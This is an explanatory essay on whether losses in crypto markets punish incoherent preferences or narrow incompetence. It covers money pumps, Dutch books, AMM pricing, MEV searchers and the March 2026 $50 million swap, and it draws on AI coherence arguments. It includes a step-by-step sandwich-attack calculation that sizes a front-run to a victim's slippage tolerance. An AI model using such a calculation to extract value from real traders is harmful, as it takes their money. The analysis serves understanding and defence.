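# Do exploitation losses in crypto markets punish incoherent preferences or narrow incompetence?

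## Incoherent preferences and how traders lose money on a blockchain

An agent has incoherent preferences when its preferences or degrees of belief break the consistency rules of expected-utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. Decision theorists have long argued that another trader can offer such an agent a series of deals that it will accept one by one, even though together they lose it money and give it nothing in return. Crypto markets seem like a good place to check whether this happens, because anyone can trade with anyone and software searches for profitable trades around the clock. People may instead lose money there for more ordinary reasons, such as slow software, careless settings and stolen keys.

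### Preferences and expected utility

A preference is a ranking of two options. An agent that prefers tea to coffee takes the tea when it can have either. The options can also be gambles. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls any set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each a "prospect". A certain cup of coffee is a prospect, and so is an even chance of tea or water.

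Expected-utility theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, that represents how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose tea has utility 10, coffee 4 and water 0. An even chance of tea or water then has expected utility 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent prefers that gamble to a sure coffee. If coffee had utility 6, the agent would take the coffee. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices all maximize expected utility on one fixed scale. The scale's units and zero point are arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a hundred to each changes none of the agent's choices.

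Decision theorists derive the pattern from four rules, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is good enough that it prefers the gamble to B, and some other gamble between A and C is bad enough that it prefers B.
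- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a gamble with A among the prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place.

A representation theorem shows that for any agent that obeys all four rules, there is some assignment of utilities under which the agent always ranks prospects by expected utility. The agent need not have calculated anything; the theorem guarantees only that an observer could describe its choices this way. The rules also don't determine what the agent should want. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to the subject, illustrates this with pizza toppings. Someone who likes onion, pineapple and mushroom to different degrees can rank them in any of six orders without breaking the rules, which exclude only rankings that run in a circle.

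### The money pump and the Dutch book

The standard objection to circular preferences is that they can lose an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and starts with an apple. A trader offers it a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, and then the original apple for the carrot and a penny. The agent accepts all three trades and ends up with the same apple and three cents less, and the trader can start again. A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together return it to its starting point with less money.

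Gustafsson argues that the agent could not escape exploitation by refusing ever to pay, because preferring a banana to an apple means preferring it by some margin. If a penny is too much, the agent would pay some smaller price.

Looking ahead is a better defence. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can see that it would accept the last one, so taking the carrot in the second trade would leave it with an apple and three cents less. It prefers to stop at the banana. It has then made an ordinary purchase, paying one penny for a fruit it likes better than the one it had.

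Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The agent again starts with an apple and knows the whole schedule:

1. It can pay a penny to keep the apple, which ends the trading.
2. If it declines, it can swap the apple for a carrot, which also ends the trading.
3. If it declines again, it can swap the apple for a banana.

At the last step the agent would take the banana, so its choice at the second step is effectively between a carrot and a banana, and it would take the carrot. Its choice at the first step is therefore between an apple less a penny and a carrot. The agent prefers apples to carrots, so it pays the penny, even though it could have kept the apple for nothing by declining every offer. This pump works against circular preferences, but philosophers still dispute whether money pumps can be used to defend all four axioms.

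Incoherent degrees of belief can also lose an agent money. Degrees of belief should behave like probabilities: none is below 0, a certainty gets 1, and the degree of belief that one or the other of two incompatible events will happen is the sum of the degrees of belief in each. Suppose an agent has a degree of belief of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. The agent values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at 60 cents too. A bookmaker sells it both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both degrees of belief were 0.4 instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1, and the agent would again lose 20 cents.

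A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose money however events turn out. (Some economists also use the term for money pumps.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general results. Whenever an agent's betting odds break the rules of probability, there is a Dutch book against it. Lehman and Kemeny each proved the converse in 1955: with suitable limits on the bets allowed, nobody can make a Dutch book against odds that obey the rules. Bruno de Finetti introduced the word "incoherent" to the subject as a term for degrees of belief that are open to a Dutch book.

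The loss is sure only if the agent makes the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent agent may never meet a bookmaker able to work out the right bets, and that it can always refuse to bet. A bookmaker who took the wrong side of each bet would give the agent a sure gain. How much an inconsistency costs therefore depends on who is available to trade and on what terms.

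### Pools that quote a price by formula

A blockchain is a public ledger with copies on many computers. The network adds transactions to it in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, a large blockchain with heavy trading, a new block is due every 12 seconds. The ledger can also store programs called smart contracts, which hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Ethereum is permissionless, meaning that nobody needs approval to use it. The exchange Uniswap is a set of smart contracts on which, according to its documentation, anyone may trade and nobody can pause the core programs or reverse a trade, even one made by mistake.

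Most exchanges keep a list of offers from buyers and sellers and match them. Uniswap uses automated pools instead. Each pool holds two assets, which other users have deposited in return for a share of the fees, and the program sets the price from the amounts it holds:

x · y = k

Here x and y are the pool's holdings of the two assets, and k must stay the same after each trade, ignoring fees. If a pool holds 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and 2,000,000 USDC (a token meant to be worth one dollar), then k is 2,000,000,000, and the price for a very small trade is 2,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2,000 USDC per ETH.

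A trader now buys ETH with 100,000 USDC. The pool's USDC rises to 2,100,000. To keep the product at k, its ETH must fall to 2,000,000,000 ÷ 2,100,000, or about 952.38, and the trader receives the difference, about 47.62 ETH. At the opening price she would have received 50. She has paid 2,100 USDC per ETH on average, and the next buyer faces a price of 2,205. The effect grows with the size of the trade relative to the pool:

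| USDC paid in | ETH received | Average price (USDC) | Price after the trade (USDC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 4.98 | 2,010 | 2,020 |
| 100,000 | 47.62 | 2,100 | 2,205 |
| 1,000,000 | 333.33 | 3,000 | 4,500 |

Fees change these amounts slightly. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) describes a version of the rule in which only the part of the payment left after the fee counts towards the price, but the whole payment stays in the pool, so k gradually rises. With a fee of 0.3 percent, the 100,000 USDC would buy about 47.48 ETH. Newer versions of Uniswap apply the formula separately within price ranges that depositors choose.

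If ETH still sells for 2,000 USDC elsewhere, a second trader can buy 47.62 ETH there for about 95,238 USDC, sell it to the pool for 100,000, and keep about 4,762 before fees. The pool is then back where it started, and the first trader's overpayment has become the second trader's profit. Such trades, known as arbitrage, keep a pool's price close to the price in other markets. When a buyer overpays, somebody is therefore usually ready to collect the difference. The buyer may still have had good reasons to overpay, if she wanted the ETH at once and had no quick way to buy it elsewhere.

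### The queue, the searchers and the builders

By default, a trade on Ethereum enters a public queue (the "public mempool") before it executes. Anyone can read the transactions waiting there. A stock exchange has a central operator that can enforce a fixed order, often first come, first served, but a decentralized network has no such operator. It also has almost no way to produce timestamps that are both precise and safe from manipulation, according to *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a report by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. Whoever assembles a block can therefore choose the order of the transactions in it.

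That order affects the price each trader gets, because every trade in a pool changes the price for the next one. Traders protect themselves with a slippage tolerance, the amount by which the price may worsen before the program cancels the trade. Uniswap's *Swaps* distinguishes slippage, which other people's trades cause while a trader's own trade is waiting, from price impact, which her own trade causes and which she can see before she confirms.

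Suppose our buyer expects 47.62 ETH and sets a tolerance of 1 percent, so she will accept no less than 47.14. If somebody else's purchase of 10,000 USDC executes first, she receives 47.16 ETH and the trade just goes through. If the earlier purchase is 20,000 USDC, the pool could give her only 46.70 ETH, so the program cancels her trade. With a tolerance of 3 percent, that trade would go through, but she would receive about 0.92 ETH less than she expected, a difference worth more than 1,800 USDC.

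Searchers run software that looks for profitable trades around other people's transactions. Some only do arbitrage between pools. Others exploit what they read in the public queue. In a sandwich attack, for instance, a searcher buys just before a pending purchase and sells just after it, at the buyer's expense. Ethereum's documentation, in *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, also describes a cruder technique. A bot copies any pending transaction that might be profitable, replaces the original address with its operator's, runs the copy privately to see whether it makes money, and if so submits it with a higher fee. The bot can take over a profitable trade even if its operator doesn't understand why the trade is profitable. Searchers compete so hard for the best-known opportunities that they may pay 90 percent or more of their revenue from them to get their transactions into the right place.

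Much of that money passes through block builders, the firms that choose and order the transactions in a block. *Becoming Immutable* (Canidio and Pahari, 2025) describes how this works. The network gives one participant, the proposer, the right to add the next block, but more than 95 percent of the time the proposer takes a finished block from a builder. Builders bid against each other for about 12 seconds, and intermediaries called relays pass the highest-paying block to the proposer. For each block that reaches the ledger, builders may assemble as many as 5,000 that do not. Three builders produce more than 90 percent of all blocks.

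A trader can keep an order out of the public queue by sending it to builders through a private channel. *The Viability of Blockchain Markets under Discrete Clearing and Paid Priority* (2026) reports that the vast majority of trading on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges goes through such channels. Whether an order is sent privately often depends on the trader's wallet, the application that creates and sends transactions. Canidio and Pahari note that MetaMask, a popular wallet, sends transactions privately by default. The trader then has to trust the channel's operator and the builders to keep the order secret.

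Other blockchains handle transactions differently, and *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) compares them. Solana has no public queue, and users' software forwards transactions to the computers due to produce the next blocks. Base and Arbitrum each have a single operator that receives and orders all transactions. Tron has a public queue but processes it in order of arrival, so traders get an earlier place by being faster, not by paying a higher fee.

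### Prices from outside

A pool can work out its price from its own holdings, but many smart contracts need facts that are not on the ledger. A lending program, for example, may accept ETH as security for a loan of USDC. If the ETH loses too much value, the program lets anyone repay the loan and take the security at a discount. The program therefore needs the current price of ETH. *SoK* (2021), a survey of the problem, explains that a smart contract cannot fetch a price from a website or a database, so an oracle has to relay it. The Bank for International Settlements' *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (2023) observes that oracles with some central control may be more efficient, but that they bring trusted parties back into a system designed to do without them. The lending program cannot independently check the price it receives. If the oracle reports that ETH has halved when it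 has not, the program will let anyone take the security behind sound loans at a discount.

### Losses from preferences and losses from circumstances

The buyer with the 3 percent tolerance ended up 0.92 ETH short, but the pool's payout calculation did not depend on her preferences. An expected-utility maximizer who placed the same order with the same tolerance, behind the same earlier purchase, would also have received 46.70 ETH.

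Canidio and Pahari measured how far a trader's result can depend on things outside her control. They collected 15,097 rejected blocks from eight minutes of Ethereum trading in December 2024 and simulated the price each user's trade would have received in every candidate block that contained it. For half of the trades, the price hardly varied. For 7 percent, the price differed from the trade's average by more than 1 percent in at least a third of those blocks. Eight minutes is a small sample, but the comparison is clean because only the block changes.

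The agent with the apple, by contrast, loses because its ranking of the three fruits is inconsistent. The other trader needed to know that ranking, but didn't need a faster connection or private news. An agent with a consistent ranking would have turned down at least one of the three trades. An agent like this is exploitable in the narrow sense, meaning that the structure of its preferences or beliefs alone exposes it to a guaranteed loss.

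Gustafsson counts a money pump as convincing only if the exploiter relies on no information about what will happen that the agent lacks, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. For example, a bookmaker who already knows tomorrow's weather can take money from a bettor whose degrees of belief are consistent, at 0.6 for rain and 0.4 against.

Narrow incompetence here means failings in information, speed, settings, inputs or security that would cost an agent money whatever its preferences. A trading program that reacts a second late to a price change is incompetent in this sense, and so is a lending program that relies on a faulty oracle. Security is the simplest case, because a thief who obtains the secret key to a blockchain account can move everything in it without knowing anything about the owner's preferences.

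## The view that exploitation pushes traders toward consistent preferences

An agent that keeps paying to get its own apple back has a reason to change, since the seller profits from repeating the trade. Some AI researchers and economists infer that inconsistent preferences cannot last among agents that compete for resources. They expect that the agent or its designers will fix the inconsistency, or that the losses will put the agent out of business. If they are right, crypto markets should be among the places where inconsistent preferences disappear fastest.

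### Inconsistency as waste

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, applies the argument to AI systems that can redesign themselves. Earlier theorists started from axioms that a rational agent ought to accept, but an AI system produced by a complicated process may not accept any axioms. Omohundro therefore starts from the fact that everything an agent does uses space, time, matter and energy. He defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up these resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. Someone with circular preferences about which city to be in will waste time and fuel driving between cities, even if nobody sets out to exploit him.

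In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that competitors have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, so their presence pushes it toward rational behavior. But they put pressure only on the faults they are currently exploiting, he says, and evolution has the same limit. When Omohundro was young, a male bird attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car for hours, and came back every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had never met a shiny bumper, so natural selection had had no chance to remove the fault. He thinks a self-improving AI would go further and search its own design for vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet, removing those that didn't take too many resources to fix. A crypto market can test only the part of his argument about competitors.

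Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes a similar case in Arbital's introduction, and shows that inconsistent preferences can cost money even when they aren't circular. He adapts an experiment known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility u, the first preference requires 0.9u < 1. The second requires 0.45u > 0.5, which is the same as 0.9u > 1.

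A trader can exploit someone with both preferences by offering her a bet on a coin flip. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whichever prize a switch selects, either a certain $1 million or a 90 percent chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the flip, she prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move it back. The switch is then where it started, and she has lost two cents. If the coin lands heads, she has lost one cent.

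Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, because another strategy available to her would have done better however the coin landed. As in the first series of fruit trades, she could have avoided it by looking ahead. Arbital offers such cases as demonstrations and leaves the general proof to theorems such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

### Consistent enough

Few defenders of the view expect perfect consistency. Arbital concedes that in complicated problems it usually takes too much computing to achieve. The more modest claim is that an advanced agent will be consistent enough that nobody can rely on its inconsistency. A strong chess program still makes mistakes, but a beginner cannot plan a game around them. If a machine is going in circles in some way that people are unable to detect, then to them it will look like an agent with consistent preferences, and they may as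 well predict its behavior on that basis. (The philosopher Adam Bales disputes the underlying inference from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility.)

One objection is that a person would notice the losses after a round or two and stop trading. Defenders reply that many counterparties can each take a little. If an agent refuses to deal again with anyone who has cost it three cents, ten thousand counterparties can still take $300 from it. On a blockchain, one operator can act as many counterparties by opening thousands of addresses for free. The agent could protect itself by refusing any trade that would complete a circle, whoever offered it. Its choices would then look more like those of a consistent agent, as the view predicts.

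In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh doubt that small losses matter so much. People fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but they rarely lose money to the same blatant trick repeatedly, even though they are not expected-utility maximizers. An AI system that kept its losses equally small would have little reason to rebuild its preferences. It might even have a reason not to, since an expected-utility maximizer sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, and an agent that understood itself poorly could leave out something it valued. Groups of agents might also agree to forgo strict rationality to stay cohesive. Armstrong and his coauthors conclude that the case for growing more consistent is strongest in a highly competitive environment, where others are likely to exploit any weakness.

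### Firms that lose money

In an older version of the argument, from economics, the agent doesn't have to notice or repair anything. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argues that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever reasoning led to the result. He imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though no traveler chose that road for its gas stations.

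Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts his argument that natural selection among firms helps justify the assumption that firms maximize profits. A firm might set its prices by habit or guesswork, but if those prices are far from the most profitable ones, it will not last. Blume and Easley describe two ways losses could drive such a firm out. If it pays for its operations from past earnings, it will eventually use them up. If it depends on investors, they will stop providing capital and may withdraw what they have already put in.

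Alchian argued more cautiously that a firm needs only to make a profit, so it needs only to do better than its actual competitors, just as a slow runner can win a race if everyone else is slower. By the same reasoning, a moderately inconsistent trader could prosper among traders who are worse. The economist Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that come close to the best possible result will survive in the long run.

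Alchian also warned that survival can be due to luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as the scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A trader who has been ahead for years may likewise be one of the lucky few among the many who started.

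Selection for profit also differs somewhat from selection for consistency. A shopkeeper who closes early because he values his evenings may have consistent preferences and still lose customers to a rival. Economists have since formally analyzed which traders survive in a market, and found mixed support for the idea that rational ones do.

### Reasoning that traders cannot exploit

One branch of AI theory defines good reasoning by whether traders can profit from it. No real agent can fully obey the rules of probability, because they require certainty about every logical truth. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to some huge number being prime breaks these rules, since arithmetic already determines whether it is. A bookmaker with a faster computer can work out the answer and win the bet.

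In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet. Suppose that each day the reasoner publishes a probability for every mathematical statement, and traders can buy or sell shares at that price that pay $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. A strategy is efficient if a computer can run it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

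For example, the reasoner might price the statement "this digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents for one distant digit after another. In the digits computed so far, 7 comes up about a tenth of the time, so a trader who kept selling these shares would gain about 10 cents per share on average, with no limit on the total. To meet the standard, the reasoner has to lower its price toward 10 cents, unless it finds a way to calculate the digits in time. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), states the main theorem, which is that for any procedure that proves statements one after another, some computable way of assigning probabilities meets the standard.

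Under this standard, whether an agent is exploitable depends on the class of traders it faces. A logical inductor can lose only a finite amount to any efficient trader, but it may lose without limit to one with far more computing power. This fits the modest version of the view, which requires an agent to be consistent only as far as its possible exploiters can check. However, the theory concerns beliefs, and it doesn't imply that circular preferences, such as a circular ranking of fruit, would disappear. Its traders are also hypothetical, whereas real traders have costs and must find someone to exploit.

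### Why the pressure should be strong in crypto markets

A blockchain comes closer to the theory than most markets do. Entry is open and trades are usually final. An address doesn't reveal who is behind it, so a victim cannot easily avoid a particular exploiter. The law may also offer less protection. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), an early study of trading bots on Ethereum, points out that trading ahead of a customer's order is often illegal in regulated markets.

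Daian and colleagues concentrated on the simplest kind of opportunity, in which a bot makes several trades in a single transaction and ends up with more of every asset involved. For example, one person might be selling a token for 2 ETH while another is offering 3 ETH for it. In an ordinary market, a trader who buys at 2 may find that the other offer has gone before she can sell. On Ethereum, a smart contract can make both trades or neither, so the bot risks little beyond its transaction fee. In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a programming mistake, and a bot bought the token and sold it to this buyer in one transaction. Daian and colleagues estimated that such trades had brought in at least $6 million by early 2019. Bots competed to trade first by offering higher fees, and in one contest a bot outbid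 its rival 55 milliseconds after the rival's last offer.

All-or-nothing trading also removes the risk that the victim of a money pump will quit halfway. If the victim is a program that automatically accepts certain trades, an exploiter can put the whole cycle into one transaction and cancel it if any step fails. A person who has to approve each trade separately can still walk away.

Searchers now have much more elaborate tools. *The Bidding Games* (2025) describes how professionals work on Polygon, another blockchain. Their software reads pending transactions, simulates how each would affect prices, and computes the most profitable route through the pools. It then submits the trade with a bid for the place right after the transaction that created the opportunity. Afterwards the operators study past auctions to see where their bots fell short and what their competitors are doing. The system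 in *More to Extract* (2026) starts from the contracts' code. It picks out tokens with certain features and pools that trade them, expresses the conditions for a profit as constraints, and solves these to produce a sequence of transactions that would make money at that moment.

Some bots submit transactions without first looking for an opportunity. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) calls this probabilistic search. The bot submits a stream of transactions that check prices as they execute and trade only if the trade would be profitable. In targeted search, a bot finds a profitable route first and then submits a transaction for it. On Base between June 2025 and February 2026, probabilistic search accounted for 23 percent of the arbitrage and 95 percent of the failed attempts. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains that fees on such chains are so low that a bot can fail most of the time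 and still make money. On Ethereum, bots can use services that simulate a transaction first and pass it on only if it would succeed.

How small an inconsistency can be before nobody bothers with it depends on what the search costs. Wu and Öz assume in their model that new bots enter until the expected profit is zero. With only one type of bot, this means

λV / m = K

where λ is the number of opportunities in a period, V is their average value, m is the number of bots and K is the cost of running one. If there are 100 opportunities a day worth $10 each, and a bot costs $50 a day to run, there will be 20 bots. Competition this intense leaves few large opportunities untouched, but an inconsistency worth less than the cost of finding and exploiting it is safe. When Base raised its minimum fee, the higher cost drove out probabilistic bots that were not finding enough opportunities to pay for their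 repeated attempts.

### What has to be true

These bots are good at finding profitable trades. For their activity to make an agent's preferences more consistent, four further things have to be true:

1. The agent's preferences are stable enough for the same inconsistency to be there the next time someone offers it a trade.
2. Someone can discover what those preferences are.
3. Someone can offer the right trades in the right order, for less than they bring in.
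4. The losses lead the agent, or whoever controls it, to change its preferences, or else they use up its money.

Crypto markets mainly help an exploiter offer the trades. They also help somewhat with finding people who have circular preferences, because anyone can read an address's past trades on the ledger. But past trades are poor evidence of a circular preference. Someone who sold ETH on Monday and bought it back at a higher price on Tuesday may have heard some news in between. A searcher also can't simulate how a person will respond to a trade before offering it, as they can with a pool.

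In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace calls the incentive to become consistent a "coherence force" and lists the conditions for it to have an effect. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in the relation between many preferences. The likely loss from it must be big enough to make fixing it a priority. The agent must also take the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing the money was fine because every trade along the way was a good one. Finally, the agent must be able to alter its own preferences, or someone with power over it, such as its creator, must do so. Grace thinks that there is generally some pressure toward consistency, but that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

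The owner of a trading program can respond quickly to losses, since she can check its balance every day and rewrite it overnight. But she cannot tell from the balance whether inconsistent preferences or a slow connection caused the losses, so she may fix the wrong thing. If she fixes nothing, the program will eventually run out of money unless she tops up its account from other income. Defenders of the view can also argue that the most inconsistent traders have probably left already, which would make them hard to find in any record of losses.

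## The view that markets punish narrow incompetence, and a test for telling the two apart

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose everything it owns by believing a lie, trading against someone who knows more, or letting a thief copy its key. On a second view of crypto markets, most losses happen in ways like these, so the markets punish narrow incompetence and would punish it just as heavily in an expected-utility maximizer. If that is right, traders who lose money learn to use faster software and safer settings, but barely change how they rank the things they want.

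### How much protection consistency gives

The philosopher Adam Bales has worked out much of the argument behind this view, though he writes about advanced AI systems, not crypto markets. He examines the claim that such systems will avoid exploitation in the narrow sense because so much effort will go into making them competent. He accepts that this effort would probably make them less exploitable, but doubts that it would make them immune, because immunity is less valuable than it seems and has drawbacks.

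A money pump costs an agent nothing unless someone operates it, and operating it takes more than knowing the agent's preferences. For example, if an AI system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

Consistency also blocks only one way of taking an agent's money. Fraudsters supply false information, investors who understand the stock market profit from those who don't, and powerful states threaten weaker ones. None of these methods requires the victim to break an axiom, so an exploiter can switch to one of them if the agent's preferences are consistent. On a blockchain, a thief would usually find it easier to trick a person into revealing her key than to work out how she ranks three tokens and sell them to her in a circle.

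Exploiters can do even less with an agent that breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B than accept any risk of C, however small, for the chance of A. Such an agent will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10 percent or one in a billion. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the agent never faces a guaranteed loss. Nobody has found a true money pump against such preferences, so even very efficient exploiters might never correct them.

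Making an agent's preferences consistent takes effort that could go into other improvements. A developer might do more for the agent's finances by teaching it about financial markets. Perfect consistency also usually takes too much computing, so the agent has to use a cruder picture of the world or settle for approximate consistency, and both have drawbacks.

Bales describes a further disadvantage for an AI system that designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it has to remove one of these preferences, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor is paying to make things worse.

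Some successful institutions already have circular preferences. Suppose a company's three-member board is choosing between projects X, Y and Z. From best to worst, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Majority voting therefore gives the board circular preferences, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Many companies in fiercely competitive industries decide by majority vote. Bales infers that either the danger of exploitation is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

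A board is harder to exploit than a trading program, however. It meets occasionally, controls its own agenda, and can adjourn if someone keeps offering to swap one project for another at a price. A program that accepts trades automatically can't do any of these things. Bales concedes that the pressure toward consistency would be greatest in situations that an agent meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk, and crypto trading could well be one of them. His argument gives reasons to expect that most losses have other causes, but confirming this requires examining the losses themselves.

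### The replacement test

One test that helps to sort losses is whether an expected-utility maximizer with the same information, speed, settings, inputs and keys as the victim would have lost as much. If so, the loss is not evidence of incoherent preferences.

The test applies an ordinary rule about evidence. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. A loss therefore supports the hypothesis that the victim was incoherent only if

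P(loss | incoherent, same circumstances) > P(loss | coherent, same circumstances)

If a thief has copied the key to an account, the two probabilities are equal. The owner may still have incoherent preferences, but the theft is not evidence of them.

The test gives a different result for the agent with the apple, because a replacement with a consistent ranking of the three fruits would refuse at least one of the trades. Likewise, a replacement whose degrees of belief in rain and dry weather add up to 1 would not have paid 60 cents for each of the two tickets.

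A smaller loss for the replacement does not by itself prove that the victim was incoherent, because consistent agents can want different things. One in a hurry, for example, will pay more for a quick trade. The replacement should therefore share as many of the victim's aims as can be held consistently. If it still loses less, the victim's preferences are worth checking for incoherence.

### A sandwich attack worked through

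A buyer submits an order to spend 100,000 USDC in the same pool, which holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. Ignoring fees, she expects 47.62 ETH. She sets a slippage tolerance of 5 percent, so she will accept no less than 45.24 ETH. Her order waits in the public queue, where anyone can read both the amount and the minimum.

An attacker wants to raise the price as far as he can without making the order fail. If he buys first and brings the pool's USDC up to Y, the buyer will receive

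2,000,000,000 ÷ Y − 2,000,000,000 ÷ (Y + 100,000)

This equals her minimum when Y is about 2,053,224, so he can spend about 53,224 USDC. He then pays to have one of his orders placed just before hers and another just after it.

| Step | USDC in the pool | ETH in the pool | Payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Attacker spends 53,224 USDC | 2,053,224 | 974.08 | 25.92 ETH to the attacker |
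| Buyer spends 100,000 USDC | 2,153,224 | 928.84 | 45.24 ETH to the buyer |
| Attacker sells his 25.92 ETH | 2,094,763 | 954.76 | 58,461 USDC to the attacker |

The attacker has made about 5,237 USDC and no longer holds any ETH. The buyer has 2.38 ETH less than she expected. If ETH still sells for 2,000 USDC elsewhere, she has paid 100,000 USDC for ETH worth about 90,476. The attacker got more than half of the difference, and the other 4,287 or so goes to whoever arbitrages the pool's price back to the market price.

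With a tolerance of 1 percent, the attacker could have spent only about 10,321 USDC without making the order fail, and his profit would have been about 1,050. In practice he would also have to pay the pool's fee, the network's fee and usually a block builder, so tight tolerances make many attacks unprofitable.

The attacker needed to know the size of the order and the minimum amount of ETH the buyer would accept, but not what she wanted the ETH for or how she ranked it against anything else. An expected-utility maximizer who placed the same order in the same queue would also have received 45.24 ETH, so the loss is not evidence that the buyer's preferences are incoherent.

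Real sandwich attacks are often much smaller. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an analysis on the forum of the research group Flashbots, traces one from 10 March 2026. One of the victims paid 625 USDC for 0.2971 ETH, when the market price implied 0.3033 ETH, and so lost about $13. The victim had used the public queue. About 85 percent of trades on decentralized exchanges, making up 95 percent of the volume, go through private channels instead.

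Published figures for such losses can be badly wrong. In another case from the same analysis, a dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million on a trade in which the user had spent $1.44. The token took a 90 percent fee on every trade. The dashboard did not account for this, so it credited the attacker with tokens he never received and valued them at an inflated price, when he had roughly broken even. Correcting three such errors reduced the average profit per attack over 30 days from about $76 to less than $1.

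### The swap of 12 March 2026

On 12 March 2026, somebody used a phone to exchange $50.4 million worth of one token for about $36,000 worth of another. The trader had deposited USDT, a dollar token like USDC, with Aave, a large lending service built from smart contracts, and wanted to hold Aave's own token, AAVE, on deposit instead. Aave's website sent the order to CoW Swap, a trading service on which independent operators called solvers compete to fill each order. Both services later published post-mortems, which The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) compares.

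The solver that filled this one first exchanged the USDT for 17,957 ETH in a large Uniswap pool, at an average of about $2,807 per ETH. At the previous day's market price of about $2,084, which *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* gives, that ETH was worth only about $37 million, so roughly $13 million of the loss came from this step. The solver then spent all the ETH in a pool on another exchange, SushiSwap, that held about $73,000 in total. According to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, an anonymous analysis of the transactions, this pool contained 17.65 ETH and 331.63 AAVE, so the trade brought in more than a thousand times as much ETH as was already there. The pool's formula explains the result:

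k = 17.65 × 331.63 ≈ 5,853

AAVE left in the pool ≈ 5,853 ÷ (17.65 + 17,957) ≈ 0.33

The pool paid out about 331.3 AAVE, nearly all it had, and no amount of ETH could have bought more than 331.63. The trader received 327.24. The difference is about equal to the four-AAVE surplus that the solver generated, according to DL News' *A crypto user accidentally swapped $50m for $37,000*.

A tight slippage tolerance did not help. Grabina (2026), an engineer at Aave, wrote on the day of the swap that the order had used the website's suggested tolerance of 1.21 percent. But the tolerance limits only how far the result may fall below the quote, and the quote was already terrible. According to CoW Swap's post-mortem, it was about 329 AAVE, which is consistent with the minimum of 324.94 in the order the trader signed. (Grabina reported a quote of fewer than 140.) The trader received 0.7 percent more than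 the minimum.

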